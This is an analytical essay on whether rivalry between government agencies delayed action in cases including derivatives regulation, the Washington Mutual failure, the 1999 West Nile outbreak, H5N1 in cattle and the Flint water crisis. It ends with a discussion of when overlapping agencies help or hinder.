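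The same day, Treasury Secretary Robert Rubin, Federal Reserve chairman Alan Greenspan and Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) chairman Arthur Levitt issued a joint statement expressing "grave concerns". They questioned the CFTC's jurisdiction and said they were prepared to seek legislation. They had not rejected the idea when they first heard it. *How Clinton Team Thwarted Effort to Regulate Derivatives*, by the watchdog group POGO, uses documents that came out years later to describe a pivotal meeting on derivatives in April.

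The objectors' main public argument was about legal certainty. American law generally required futures to trade on regulated exchanges, and a court could refuse to enforce a private contract that turned out to be a future. In 1993 the CFTC had exempted many swaps from this requirement without deciding whether they were futures. The SEC pointed out in testimony to Congress that the CFTC could attach new rules to the exemption only if swaps were futures or commodity options. Anyone losing money on a swap that the exemption did not cover might then ask a court to cancel it. The risk was greatest for swaps tied to individual shares, because the law banned futures on single shares and did not let the CFTC make exceptions.

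The CFTC answered that the release changed no existing exemption and that any new restrictions would apply only to later contracts. That answer dealt with part of the problem, but not with swaps outside the exemption. The Treasury Department told Congress that the quick objection seemed to have reassured the market somewhat, though traders were still worried.

Summers, Rubin's deputy, made a broader claim in *Treasury Deputy Secretary Lawrence H. Summers Testimony Before the Senate Committee*, saying that the release worried everyone with an interest in the market. But the dealers had the largest interest, and they also stood to gain from avoiding regulation. Michael Greenberger, then a senior CFTC official, later recalled that Summers had telephoned Born to say that thirteen bankers were in his office and thought she would cause a financial crisis.

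The SEC had the clearest turf motive. In December 1997 it had proposed its own lighter rules for securities firms that dealt in derivatives, and the CFTC's plans could have conflicted with them. But the Treasury and the Federal Reserve did not ask to regulate swaps themselves. Greenspan thought that professional traders had enough reason to monitor each other. This was not a turf war in Herrera and colleagues' sense, because the objectors mostly wanted no agency to regulate swaps.

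In September 1998 Long-Term Capital Management, a hedge fund with huge derivatives positions, nearly collapsed, and the Federal Reserve Bank of New York arranged for a group of banks to rescue it. The near-collapse seemed to support Born, but the next month Congress barred the CFTC from issuing new rules on swaps until the end of March 1999. The chairmen of the two congressional agriculture committees, which oversaw the CFTC, also requested a study from the President's Working Group on Financial Markets, made up of the heads of the four agencies. At a later Senate hearing, the Senate committee's chairman linked the request to both the fund's near-collapse and the prospect that the CFTC would regulate swaps on its own.

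Born left in June 1999. That November the group, with the support of her successor, William Rainer, unanimously recommended that Congress exclude many swaps from the law that the CFTC enforced. Congress largely followed this advice in the Commodity Futures Modernization Act of December 2000, which also left the SEC with little power over swaps tied to securities beyond pursuing fraud.

Turf does not easily explain this outcome, because the CFTC gave up jurisdiction once it had a new chairman and the SEC gained very little. The outcome also casts doubt on the claim that the objectors cared only about legal certainty, since Congress could have declared existing swaps enforceable without putting most of the market beyond the regulators' reach. The dealers encouraged a shared belief that the market needed little regulation, and that belief explains more. The quarrel over jurisdiction probably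 made it easier to isolate Born, but she would have faced strong opposition without it.

The financial crisis of 2008 ended the delay. Credit default swaps, which pay out if a borrower defaults, helped bring the insurer AIG close to bankruptcy, and in 2010 Congress gave the CFTC and the SEC authority over most swaps. We can't know whether Born's questions would have led to rules that protected AIG, which sold many of its riskiest swaps years after she left. The Office of Thrift Supervision, AIG's federal supervisor, could have examined those contracts before the crisis.

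### Washington Mutual, 2008

The Office of Thrift Supervision was also the main regulator of Washington Mutual, a Seattle savings bank that specialised in risky home loans. The Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation (FDIC) insured the bank's deposits, so it would have to pay customers if the bank failed. The thrift office closed the bank on September 25, 2008. Its collapse was the largest bank failure in American history, according to the Senate Permanent Subcommittee on Investigations' *Senate Subcommittee Holds Second Hearing on Wall Street and the Financial Crisis*.

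Both agencies saw problems early. The Treasury and FDIC Offices of Inspector General's *Evaluation of Federal Regulatory Oversight of Washington Mutual Bank* (2010) reports that the thrift office's examiners repeatedly criticised the bank's lending standards and controls. The FDIC separately rated the bank's risk to the insurance fund on a scale from A (low) to E (serious). It lowered the rating from B to B/C in 2004, to C in mid-2007, to D in early 2008 and to E a few months later.

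But the thrift office set the official safety rating. On a scale from 1, the best, to 5, the rating stayed at 2 until February 2008, when the office downgraded it to 3. The bank's insurance premiums depended largely on this rating, and the FDIC's own rating did not affect them. Still, the FDIC did not challenge the official rating before 2008. Its examiners thought a 2 was right because the risky loans had not yet produced losses.

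The two agencies quarrelled first over access to Washington Mutual and later over its ratings. Until 2005 the FDIC was the main regulator of a smaller bank in the same group, and the thrift office routinely used FDIC examiners to help with its own examinations. The FDIC lost that role when the smaller bank merged into Washington Mutual. After that, it assigned one examiner to the bank full-time and could send in other staff only under a 2002 agreement between the regulators. It had to show that the bank was already in trouble or getting worse, and the thrift office decided whether it had. The Treasury and FDIC Offices of Inspector General called this circular, because the FDIC needed access to find out how risky the bank was.

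In September 2006 the thrift office refused the FDIC's request to take part in an examination. Its internal emails show that it read the agreement as requiring a rating of 3 or worse, although the text also allowed access when a bank was deteriorating. In its letter, the office argued that the FDIC had not disagreed with any of its findings. The FDIC replied that the agreement did not require it to disagree. After officials in Washington took up the matter, the thrift office gave way in November, but said it did not want FDIC staff to take an active part in its work. In 2007 it let FDIC examiners in but then kept them away from the home-loan files, which worried the FDIC most.

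The agreement did not change between the refusal and the reversal, but more senior people had become involved, which suggests that the rules were not the whole reason for refusing. According to the inspectors, requests to review information at the bank came across as an insult to the abilities of the thrift office's examiners.

The ratings dispute began in May 2008. The FDIC used a new model of how much capital the bank might need in the long run, and concluded that the bank was $5 billion short and deserved a 4. The FDIC's regional office sent a memorandum making the case on August 11, and on August 28 the two regional offices failed to agree. On September 8 a senior FDIC official wrote to the thrift office's chief operating officer to ask for a meeting that week. The chief operating officer replied that the regional staff should finish their own exchange first, since they had not had a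 chance to answer in writing. The FDIC then told the bank's new chief executive directly that it intended to rate the bank a 4. The thrift office agreed to a 4 on September 18, seven days before the bank failed.

Senator Carl Levin, who chaired the Senate investigation, was certain this was a turf war. In Financial Planning's *Pitiful OTS Blamed for Wamu's Fall*, he tells John Reich, the thrift office's former director, "You wouldn't even give them a desk". Levin added that the office stood up to the FDIC but not to the bank. That contrast supports his view, because an office that was simply timid or short of staff would probably have been as accommodating towards the FDIC as towards the bank.

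The office also had a financial reason to be lenient. The bank's fees provided 12 to 15 per cent of the office's budget, more than any other bank's, according to the Senate staff report cited in InvestmentNews' *Chummy OTS blew it on WaMu*. Banks could change regulators by changing their charters, as the mortgage lender Countrywide did when it moved to the thrift office in 2007. The Regulatory Review's *Report on Financial Crisis Singles Out the Office of Thrift Supervision* (2011) describes the office's record as regulatory capture, in which a regulator promotes the interests of the firms it oversees.

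Capture explains the weak supervision better than rivalry does, because the office failed to act even on warnings from its own examiners. They made hundreds of findings about Washington Mutual, but the office relied largely on the bank to track whether it had addressed them, and the office never used its formal enforcement powers. It might well have done little about the FDIC's warnings even if the two agencies had been on excellent terms.

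The two agencies' jobs also gave them different interests. William Isaac, a former FDIC chairman, pointed out in August 2008 that a troubled bank's main regulator wants to restore it to health, while the insurer wants to deal with it quickly, before its remaining value disappears. Officials at the two agencies could therefore look at the same loans and disagree in good faith about what to do.

The FDIC could have acted without the thrift office's consent, but only after recommending action in writing, waiting up to 60 days, and getting approval from its own board, which included the thrift office's director. FDIC officials briefly considered this route in 2008 and decided it would be easier to persuade the thrift office to change its rating.

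How much harm the rivalry did is uncertain. By May 2008 the bank had already made the loans that ruined it, so a lower rating that month might have brought stronger enforcement but could not have undone them. The Los Angeles Times' *WaMu failed because of run on bank, former regulatory chief says* reports that Reich blamed the failure on customers who withdrew $16.4 billion in the panic of September 2008. The inspectors blamed the lending strategy. The loans help explain why customers were nervous enough to start the run, which explains why the bank failed when it did.

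Better access in 2006 or 2007 might have helped more, since the bank was still lending. But by 2005 the FDIC already knew enough to write that the bank was riskier than its balance sheet suggested, yet it accepted the official rating for three more years. The loan files might have changed its mind, or its examiners might have responded as they did to the evidence they had, by pointing out that the borrowers were still paying. The FDIC eventually sold the bank to JPMorgan Chase at no loss to the insurance fund, although shareholders lost heavily.

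### West Nile virus, 1999

In the summer of 1999, crows were dying in New York City. By late August, birds had also died at the Bronx Zoo, and a hospital in Queens was treating several elderly patients with brain inflammation and unusual muscle weakness. For several weeks, separate groups of experts investigated the bird and human cases. GAO's *West Nile Virus Outbreak* (2000) gives a day-by-day account, based partly on officials' memories.

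On September 3 CDC announced that the patients had St Louis encephalitis, a viral disease that mosquitoes spread in much of the United States. The city began spraying that day. But scientists had never known this virus to kill the birds that carry it, so either the dying birds had something else or CDC had misidentified the virus.

Tracey McNamara, the zoo's head pathologist, suspected the outbreaks were connected. On September 9 she called CDC, which referred her to its laboratory for mosquito-borne diseases in Fort Collins, Colorado. A section chief there told her it was the wrong place for exotic birds and suggested a Department of Agriculture laboratory in Iowa. She called again and asked a secretary for the forms to submit samples. The secretary emailed to ask whether this was all right, and a CDC ecologist answered that he was willing to look at them. The next day a colleague advised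 the ecologist to speak to the section chief first, since the chief had already turned McNamara down.

The ecologist was not convinced of a link either, and told the city's epidemiologists that the two outbreaks were probably a coincidence. On September 13 he visited the zoo and asked for blood from live birds. The head veterinarian refused, to avoid stressing them further, and offered samples from dead birds instead. The ecologist declined because he was busy with a survey of live birds.

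Meanwhile, the Iowa laboratory had isolated a virus from the birds. It did not appear to be St Louis encephalitis, but the laboratory lacked the chemicals to identify it and contacted CDC on September 16. CDC asked for a sample and recommended shipping it after the weekend. The sample reached Fort Collins on September 21, and two days later CDC identified a virus like West Nile, which had never appeared in the Western Hemisphere. By then McNamara had also persuaded an Army laboratory to test her birds. On September 27 CDC announced that the same virus was making people ill. There were 62 confirmed cases, and seven people died.

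CDC identified the virus two weeks after McNamara's first call, and two days after it received a virus sample from the birds. Testing dead birds earlier might have saved a week or more. CDC's reasons for not doing so seem mostly honest. Its first tests on patients fitted St Louis encephalitis, which was by far the most likely cause. It had left West Nile out of those tests because there were about 30 viruses to choose from, and other experts told GAO that this was reasonable at the time. The laboratory was also overwhelmed. New York normally sent it 10 to 20 human samples a year, but sent more than 1,200 in 1999.

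A zoo could hardly take over CDC's work or budget, so McNamara was not much of a rival. She had trouble because zoo animals did not fall clearly within any agency's territory. The Department of Agriculture dealt with domestic animals and the US Geological Survey with wildlife. The state health laboratory had no materials for testing birds, so it had also turned away samples from the state's own wildlife pathologist, who examined about 400 dead birds that August. This looks more like the mutual neglect that Downs described than a fight over territory.

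One omission does look a little like rivalry. The state laboratory had repeatedly failed to confirm St Louis encephalitis with a different kind of test, so in mid-September its officials sent patients' brain tissue to a researcher at the University of California. They did not tell the scientists at Fort Collins, who might have taken this as a challenge to their diagnosis. But CDC staff from Atlanta had taken part in the discussion, and the officials said they had not mentioned it because they expected to wait weeks or months for results. The researcher in fact identified a closely related virus on September 24. CDC later complained that GAO had overemphasized the birds, given that tests on human tissue were pointing to the same answer.

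New and better evidence ended the delay, without any order from senior officials. The delay did little harm because the city was already spraying against mosquitoes. The main change to the public advice was to avoid mosquitoes by day as well as at night, since some species that carry West Nile are active in daylight.

### Bird flu in dairy cattle, from 2024

The response to H5N1 bird flu in dairy cattle gives a more recent, rough check on whether divided responsibility still slows action. The Department of Agriculture confirmed the virus in cattle in Texas and Kansas in March 2024. The department was responsible for the cattle, FDA for the milk and CDC for infected people, while the states did much of the work on farms. In late April the department ordered tests for dairy cows before they crossed state lines, but it did not order a national programme of milk testing until December. Researchers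 complained that the department released genetic data slowly and left out when and where it had collected the samples.

The department may have withheld the missing details, but it also needed the cooperation of farmers, who feared losing money if their herds tested positive. CDC generally could not investigate on a farm without the agreement of the state and the owner. A department whose job includes supporting agriculture may also hesitate to burden farmers, even if it has a good relationship with the health agencies. The division of duties probably slowed the response, since animal, milk and human testing each needed a different party's agreement. This fragmented authority does not establish that the agencies were competing.

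### Rating the evidence

| Case | Evidence for rivalry | Strongest alternative | Probable effect of rivalry |
|---|---|---|---|
| Derivatives | Moderate. The objectors disputed the CFTC's jurisdiction, and the SEC had a competing proposal. | A shared belief in light regulation, with lobbying by dealers and real legal uncertainty | It helped to isolate Born but was probably not decisive. |
| Washington Mutual | Strong. Letters and emails record the refusals of access. | The thrift office's leniency towards a bank that paid much of its budget | It delayed access and perhaps the lower rating, but probably did not cause the failure. |
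| West Nile virus | Weak. The zoo was not competing with CDC. | Honest error, an overloaded laboratory and no clear channel for zoo animals | Little or none |
| H5N1 in cattle | Weak. Slow data sharing has several possible explanations. | Limited federal power on farms and concern for the industry | Unclear |

These ratings cannot show how often rivalry delays action, because the cases are not a representative sample. People remember Born and McNamara because they turned out to be right. An official who warned of a danger that never arrived is unlikely to appear in a documentary, and her colleagues' doubts would look like good judgement. Famous cases therefore make resistance to warnings look more foolish than it usually is.

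Studying only failures can also make rivalry look harmful when it makes no difference. Suppose agencies send each other 1,000 warnings, 800 of them between rivals, and 4 per cent fail whether or not the agencies are rivals. Then 32 of the 40 failures will involve rivals. An investigator who looked only at the failures would find rivalry in 80 per cent of them and might easily blame it.

To avoid this mistake, researchers would have to count the warnings that succeed as well as those that fail, and compare how often they fail between rival agencies and between agencies on good terms. But there are few records of the successes. The inspectors' report covers the years before 2005, when FDIC examiners routinely helped the thrift office with its examinations, only because the bank later failed.

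## Why did federal and Michigan regulators take so long to act on lead in Flint's water?

In April 2014 the city of Flint, Michigan, stopped buying treated water from Detroit and began supplying its nearly 100,000 customers from the Flint River. The city did not add a chemical to keep the water from corroding lead pipes, and lead got into the tap water. The EPA learned of high lead levels in one home's water in February 2015 and of the missing corrosion treatment that April. The agency did not order Michigan to act until January 2016, three months after Flint had gone back to Detroit's water.

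Unlike the West Nile warning, which came from a zoo, the Flint warning came in writing from one of the EPA's own specialists, and the EPA had the legal power to act on it.

### Primacy and the lead rule

The EPA sets national standards for drinking water but lets a state enforce them if the state's own rules are at least as strict. Under this arrangement, called primacy, the state is mainly responsible for enforcement and the EPA oversees it. Michigan has had primacy since 1978, and nearly every other state has it too. The EPA Office of Inspector General's *Management Weaknesses Delayed Response to Flint Water Crisis* (2018) stresses that the EPA can still enforce the law itself. But the EPA's Chicago office, Region 5, relied heavily on what Michigan's Department of Environmental Quality told it.

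Water usually picks up lead after it leaves the treatment plant, from household plumbing or from the service line that connects a house to the water main. The federal Lead and Copper Rule of 1991 therefore requires cities with more than 50,000 water customers to use corrosion control. Detroit did this by adding orthophosphate, which coats the inside of pipes.

The rule contains two lead thresholds that are easy to confuse. The first is the federal action level of 15 parts per billion (ppb). A utility tests the homes most at risk, and if more than 10 per cent of them are above 15 ppb, it must warn the public and start replacing lead service lines. Regulators therefore report the 90th percentile, the level that nine samples in ten do not exceed. The second threshold, 5 ppb, allowed a large system to avoid corrosion control if its lead stayed at or below that level in two consecutive six-month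 rounds of testing. No amount of lead in drinking water is safe, even below these thresholds.

In the first half of 2015, Flint collected 71 water samples, which put it over the action level for lead. State officials then told the city to leave out two that they said violated testing guidelines, and the remaining 69 put it under, according to Michigan Public (2015), a public radio network. Flint could have had seven of the 71 results above 15 ppb and still passed, but it had eight, or 11.3 per cent. Without the two excluded samples, it had six out of 69, or 8.7 per cent. The official 90th percentile was 11 ppb.

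Michigan Public (2015) reported in a second story that one of the two samples, which contained 104 ppb, appears to have come from the home of LeeAnne Walters. An EPA official had told the state in a February email that the results from her home "still have to be included" in the calculation, according to Flint Water Study (2015), a Virginia Tech research team's website that published the email. The state may have had a technical reason to exclude them, but doing so removed the worst known result from a figure meant to detect lead.

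Dropping the two samples meant that Flint did not have to warn the whole city or replace pipes. Flint still needed corrosion control, because even the lower figure of 11 ppb was more than twice the 5 ppb at which a large city had to have it.

The other samples probably understated the problem as well. The city told residents to run their taps the night before taking a sample, which washes out some of the lead. It also had no accurate list of homes with lead service lines, and it later acknowledged that not all of its 2015 sampling sites had met the selection criteria (City of Flint, 2016).

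### From the river to the Walters home

The EPA Office of Inspector General reconstructed the events from emails, records and interviews. On April 17, 2014, Flint's water quality manager told the state that if the city sent river water to customers in the next couple of weeks, it would be against his direction. The city switched to river water on April 25. Five days later, the state told Flint to run two six-month rounds of tests to see whether it needed corrosion control.

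Residents soon complained about the water's colour and smell. The city found *E. coli* in August, and in December the water exceeded the limit for a group of chemicals that form when chlorine reacts with organic matter. According to the Michigan Civil Rights Commission's *Flint Water Crisis Report*, General Motors said that it could no longer use the water because it was corroding parts. None of this proved that there was lead in the water, although the corrosion might have led someone to ask whether the pipes were corroding too.

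The city's first test at the Walters home, on February 18, 2015, found 104 ppb of lead. Walters called the EPA's Region 5 on February 26, and Region 5 contacted the state the same day. The inspectors described state staff as puzzled about why the EPA saw "this one sample as such a big deal". On February 27, a state manager told Region 5 that Flint had an optimised corrosion control programme. A second test at the house, in early March, found 397 ppb.

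On April 24 the state corrected its February statement, telling Region 5 that Flint had no corrosion control and did not need any. The inspectors do not establish whether the February statement was a lie or a mistake. But a department employee had confirmed by email in June 2014 that Flint would not be adding orthophosphate, so the correct information was in the department's records.

State officials also attributed the lead to Walters's own plumbing. Miguel Del Toral, a regulations manager at Region 5, went to look. In a memo of June 24, 2015, *High Lead Levels in Flint, Michigan*, he reported that nearly all the plumbing in the house was plastic (Del Toral, 2015). The lead was coming from outside, through a service line made partly of lead. Samples from the kitchen tap contained between 200 and 13,200 ppb of lead, even though Walters had run the tap for about 25 minutes the night before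 to clear out standing water. One of her children had a blood lead level of 2 micrograms per decilitre before the switch and 6.5 after it.

Del Toral thought the danger extended well beyond one house. Lead service lines were common in Flint, the whole system lacked treatment, and the city's sampling method could give residents a false sense of security. He recommended to his superiors that the EPA follow up on its offer of expert help, review whether Flint was breaking the rule, and check whether the state was applying it properly. He also cited the regulation that let the regional administrator overrule a state's treatment decision. He sent copies of his memo to four state officials.

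### How officials received the memo

A Region 5 manager gave the memo to an affected resident, and it reached the press in July. The EPA declined an interview, but its spokesperson said the memo had leaked before regulators could check the extent of the problem, according to Michigan Public's *Leaked internal memo shows federal regulators' concerns about lead in Flint's water* (2015). On July 9, Flint's mayor held a press conference to assure residents that the water was safe.

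The World's *The mom and the EPA ‘rogue employee’ who exposed Flint’s water crisis* (2016) reports that Susan Hedman, the Region 5 administrator, apologised for the way the memo had got out. The "rogue employee" label that Del Toral had acquired was misleading. He told Michigan Public (2016) that there were "no surprises in that memo", because EPA staff had already discussed all the issues with the state.

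Hedman wrote to the mayor on July 10 that the EPA would work with the state on lead. A senior official had told her that the region and the state were close to an agreement on corrosion control. She later told the inspectors that nobody had conveyed how serious the problem was. That may be true, but a memo from her own office reported a lead reading of 13,200 ppb.

Michigan officials continued to reassure the public. The City of Flint's *Frequently Asked Questions* told residents that blood tests in the year after the switch showed no significant change in lead levels among the city's children. The state health department held data that could have tested this claim. According to the *Final Report* (2016) of the Flint Water Advisory Task Force, which Governor Rick Snyder appointed in October 2015, the department was slow to analyse the data and reluctant to share them with outside researchers.

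Researchers outside the regulatory agencies settled the dispute over lead in Flint's water. Marc Edwards, an engineer at Virginia Tech, and his team tested water from homes across the city in August and September. Lead exceeded 15 ppb in 43 homes, 100 ppb in seven and 1,000 ppb in one. On September 24 Mona Hanna-Attisha, a local paediatrician, released a study showing that the number of children with elevated blood lead had risen by 90 per cent after the switch. A week later the state's chief medical officer confirmed her results.

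Flint returned to Detroit's water on October 16. Two days later, the head of the state's drinking-water office admitted that his staff had misinterpreted the federal rule. But the river water had damaged the pipes, and lead in the city's water did not fall below the action level until late 2016.

### What did the rule require?

The state interpreted the change of water source as a fresh start, which let Flint run two rounds of tests to see whether it needed corrosion control and take up to five years to get the treatment right. Officials also saw little point in studying treatment for the river when the city expected to change to another supplier in about a year. But Region 5 regarded Flint as an existing system with a new source, and thought the city had to maintain corrosion control throughout.

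Region 5 had the better argument, and the dispute should have ended early even on the state's terms. The first round of tests, which finished in December 2014, gave a 90th percentile lead level of 6 ppb, above the 5 ppb limit for going without treatment. The state waited for the second round instead of telling Flint to start treatment.

The record is less clear on how firmly Region 5 pressed its view. Its managers told the inspectors that in June 2015 they had advised the state that the rule required continuous treatment, but a state manager denied that Region 5 had advised starting it then. According to the inspectors' timeline, Region 5 said on June 10 that Flint was "likely" to need corrosion control. There was also some honest technical caution within the EPA. In May, one of its experts had recommended making treatment part of a long-term plan because the city's water had several problems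 at once.

When Region 5 and the state met on July 21, the state agreed that Flint should begin corrosion control as soon as possible but still rejected Region 5's interpretation and asked for a legal opinion from EPA headquarters. In August the state gave the city six months to optimise treatment. Region 5 did not formally request the opinion until September 30. It said it had delayed formal action because it was waiting for an interpretation, while headquarters staff blamed Region 5 for describing the situation without urgency. On November 3, after Flint had stopped using river water, headquarters issued a general memo confirming that large systems must always maintain corrosion control.

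### Who could compel action?

Region 5 had several ways to put pressure on Michigan or to bypass it.

| Power | When the EPA can use it | Did Region 5 use it? |
|---|---|---|
| Demand information | To check whether a water system is obeying the rules | Yes |
| Set the corrosion treatment itself | The state misses a deadline, abuses its discretion or makes a technically indefensible decision | No |
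| Issue an enforcement order or sue | The state does not act against a violation | No |
| Issue an emergency order | Contamination may pose an imminent and substantial danger to health, and state and local authorities have not acted to protect people | No, but headquarters did in January 2016 |
| Put conditions on federal grants | The state does not comply with the terms | No |
| Take away primacy | The state no longer meets the requirements for it | No |

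The emergency order was the fastest of the stronger options. It could have forced the state and city to supply other water, measure the extent of the contamination or begin repairs. The EPA Office of Inspector General's *Management Alert* (2016) concluded that Region 5 had the authority and enough information to issue one in June 2015. The region knew by then that Flint had no corrosion control, that the first round of tests had exceeded 5 ppb, and that at least four homes were above the action level. It also knew that neither the state nor the city had told residents about the risk.

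Region 5 believed it could not issue an emergency order while the state was taking its own steps, a limit it called a "jurisdictional bar". But under EPA guidance from 1991, the agency should go ahead if a state's action was too weak or too slow. Region 5 formally briefed the enforcement office at EPA headquarters in September. Staff there recommended an emergency order, but Region 5 still declined to issue one.

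Headquarters then also waited, and its enforcement office continued to rely on Region 5's view that Michigan was acting. The office could issue such an order itself only in cases that involved several regions or had national significance, though the EPA's administrator did not face this limit. On January 21, 2016, the administrator, Gina McCarthy, directed the office to issue the order, and Hedman announced her resignation the same day.

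The inspectors wrote after the damage was known. In June, lead in four homes may not have looked like an emergency in a city of Flint's size. Orders of this kind against a city in a state with primacy were also rare. Most of the orders the inspectors found in public records concerned Wyoming or Indian country, where the EPA enforces the law directly. The 1991 guidance gave no examples of state action that would count as adequate. These points make Region 5's hesitation in June easier to understand, but they do not excuse its hesitation in the autumn, when researchers had found lead across the city and headquarters had recommended an order.

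A federal order in late June could have shortened Flint's use of the river by at most 16 weeks. The city used the river for almost 18 months, and 10 of those months had passed before Walters called the EPA. Earlier federal action could still have brought residents bottled water and filters sooner, but only Michigan could have prevented most of the exposure.

### How the task force divided the blame

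The Flint Water Advisory Task Force found the state's environmental department primarily responsible. In a December 2015 letter to the governor, it said the department had a culture of "passive technical compliance", according to Michigan Public (2015). The department's director and spokesman resigned the day the letter became public. The task force's final report, in March 2016, also criticised the state health department and held the governor ultimately accountable for decisions by the agencies under him.

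The task force also blamed Flint's emergency managers. Michigan law allowed the governor to appoint them to run a financially troubled city in place of its elected officials. Since they answered to the state, the task force counted their mistakes as the state's. It found that city staff were unprepared to run the treatment plant full-time but had acted on bad advice from the state. It criticised the EPA for being slow and for tolerating the state's resistance, and thought the November memo clarified something that was already clear.

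Bridge Magazine's *Report finds ‘environmental injustice’ in Flint water crisis* emphasised the panel's view that state officials should stop implying that the federal government and the city were equally at fault. The panel could not compel testimony. But the governor had chosen its members, so their decision to blame mainly his own administration is hard to dismiss as partisan.

### Rivalry, deference and other explanations

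Michigan's environmental department behaved in some ways like an agency protecting its turf. It waited months before accepting the EPA's offer of lead experts, and its staff were at times dismissive. Accepting Del Toral's findings would have meant admitting that the department had given Flint bad advice, and officials worried about their reputation would be expected to resist that kind of warning most.

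However, the department also dismissed residents, university researchers and a paediatrician, none of whom could have taken over its work. This suggests that officials were defending their earlier decision against all critics rather than competing with the EPA. The task force also found that the state's two departments communicated infrequently and, when they did, assumed that health problems had nothing to do with the new water source. This looks more like neglect of a shared problem than competition to control it.

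Region 5 relied on meetings, offers of help and telephone calls. Hedman called the state and the mayor in mid-September to urge action, and called the state again on September 27 to ask for faster treatment and bottled water. This was nearly the opposite of what a theory of turf would predict, because an agency eager for authority would have taken the chance to overrule Michigan.

This deference predated the crisis. In 2010, a contractor reviewing Michigan's drinking-water programme for the EPA found that the state, short of money, had stopped carrying out ten federal requirements, and recommended restoring them all. Region 5 defended the cuts as an "innovative" way to keep water safe on a tight budget, and by 2015 the state had stopped carrying out eleven. One cut ended penalties for utilities that failed to file a form showing where they had taken lead samples and why. Such forms might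 have drawn attention to Flint's poor choice of homes to sample.

Region 5 had practical reasons to stay on good terms with Michigan, which had more than 11,000 water systems to supervise. Region 5 would presumably have struggled to do the work itself if it had taken over enforcement, and this dependence on the state made it hard to threaten the state. Deference therefore explains the federal delay better than rivalry does. Legal uncertainty gave Region 5 a respectable reason to defer, but advice from headquarters in September removed most of that uncertainty.

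Emergency managers switched Flint to river water because it was a cheaper temporary source until a new regional pipeline was ready. In October 2014, members of the governor's staff suggested going back to Detroit's water, but officials set the idea aside because of the cost and because the environmental department kept saying that the river water was safe. In January 2015, Detroit offered to reconnect the city and waive a $4 million fee, and Flint declined. An emergency loan from the state that April then barred the city from going back to Detroit's water without the state's permission. Cost cannot be the whole explanation, though, because river water with proper corrosion control would probably have released much less lead, and the decision to omit that treatment came from misreading the rule.

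The task force called Flint "a clear case of environmental injustice", meaning that a poor, majority-Black city received less protection than other places would have. That comparison can't be tested directly, but the task force cited the city's demographics and the emergency-manager system, which left residents almost no way to change decisions about their own water. Its conclusion did not require proof that any official intended to harm them.

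Region 5's handling of complaints gives this explanation some support. It received 87 complaints from Flint between May 2014 and January 2016, 30 of which mentioned lead. Many people got a form letter advising them to contact the state or the city, the bodies they were complaining about. The inspectors found no record of a reply to 11 complaints. Region 5 staff said that complaints about the look or smell of water rarely indicate lead and are common in poorly funded systems like Flint's. They may be right about the general pattern, but if officials expect poor cities to have bad water, their residents will need stronger evidence than others before anyone investigates.

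The timing of the state's reversal suggests that publicity made the biggest difference. By September 2015, two sets of outside findings were public, and people could no longer blame one family's plumbing. The law had not changed, and the state had known about the missing treatment all along. The task force doubted that the EPA would enforce the law aggressively without widespread public outrage. Walters's persistence and the leak for which Hedman apologised may have done more to end the exposure than any formal power.

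### Changes after Flint

When Del Toral wrote his memo, the Safe Drinking Water Act allowed the EPA to warn Flint's residents directly but did not require it to. On the day of the emergency order, McCarthy introduced a policy telling EPA leaders to encourage staff to report serious public-health threats to their superiors, including threats that other authorities were failing to address. By May 2018, the EPA had also trained about 1,300 drinking-water professionals in the lead rule. Michigan resumed most of the work it had dropped. Since 2017, Region 5 has required states to submit plans for any federal requirement they cannot yet carry out.

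The inspectors made nine recommendations in 2018. One was that the EPA adopt a clear policy on the steps it will take when a state fails to act, and the agency promised to decide on one by July 2019. Another was that the EPA check every year whether states are enforcing the whole lead rule. EPA officials said they valued national oversight but wanted to develop it with the states, perhaps starting with a pilot. The inspectors did not accept this response.

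Flint's water has improved a great deal. Its 90th percentile for lead was 3 ppb in the first half of 2025, according to *Flint water system marks ninth year of compliance* (2025), a press release from EGLE, Michigan's current environmental department.

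## When does having several agencies help, and what makes one answer another?

A Virginia Tech team tested Flint's water after the city had already done so, and its results did more to settle the dispute than any official test. Overlap, where more than one body can do the same task, gives agencies something to fight over, but it also gives a second group the chance to catch a mistake.

### The case for overlap

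The political scientist Martin Landau (1969) defended overlap with a story about a flight whose crew had prepared for an emergency. The pilot told him afterwards that something had been wrong with the rudder, but that other features of the aircraft had let him compensate. Landau concluded that airliners are reliable because they are "very redundant". Government reformers usually try to remove redundancy, but Landau warned that if an organization had only the "absolutely minimal number of parts", "error could not be detected" (quoted in Acquisition Talk's *DoD’s attempt at rational calculus may be the height of folly*, 2021).

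A second office can greatly reduce the number of missed dangers if its errors are independent of the first's. If each office misses 20 per cent of dangers and both examine the same cases, the second will miss 20 per cent of what the first missed, so only 4 per cent of dangers escape both. A single office would have to cut its miss rate from 20 to 4 per cent to match that, which may be much harder than setting up a second office of the same quality.

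This result assumes that either office can start a response. If both have to agree, a danger gets through whenever one of them misses it, and the share of dangers that nobody acts on rises from 20 to 36 per cent. Requiring agreement does reduce false alarms. If each office wrongly raises the alarm in 10 per cent of harmless cases, both will do so in only 1 per cent, compared with 19 per cent where one alarm is enough. Giving a second agency a veto therefore helps prevent needless recalls, but it must be able to act alone to protect people from poison. Governments often create a veto when they divide authority. When bird flu reached dairy farms, for example, federal investigators needed the consent of both the state and the owner.

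Overlap also costs money, both inside and outside government. In *Bureaucratic redundancy and administrative burden*, Xiong, Wang and colleagues linked overlapping agencies in China to higher compliance costs for contractors on public-private partnerships.

### When two offices do worse than one

An official, unlike a spare control on an aircraft, might do less because there is a backup. An inspector who knows that another office will check the same juice can reasonably spend the afternoon on something else. If inspectors in both offices think this way, each office's miss rate might rise from 20 to 50 per cent. Together they would then miss 25 per cent of dangers, more than the 20 per cent missed by one diligent office working alone. In this example, the second office stops being useful once each office's miss rate passes about 45 per cent, because 0.45 × 0.45 is roughly 0.20.

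Those figures are invented, but *A Strategic Theory of Bureaucratic Redundancy* (Ting, 2003) established the general point with a formal model. Earlier work had treated an agency's behaviour as fixed. Ting let agencies choose their effort or their policy and have different aims from the politician who assigns the work. He found that several agencies can be less effective than one, because each may leave the effort to the others.

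He also found that overlap can help a politician whose agencies do not share her aims, but helps less if even one agency nearly does. She may not need overlap if she can take the task away from an agency that does it badly. The Washington Mutual case fits this fairly well. A second supervisor was worth having because the first depended on the bank's fees, and it would have added less if the first had wanted to find problems at the bank.

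Rivalry might make agencies less likely to rely on each other to spot dangers. Two offices on good terms can each trust the other to look, whereas an office that would enjoy exposing its rival's mistake has a reason to keep looking. But it also has a reason to withhold what it finds. A government that wants the extra effort without the secrecy has to reward officials both for finding a danger and for reporting it quickly, and quick reporting is harder to measure.

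### Shared blind spots

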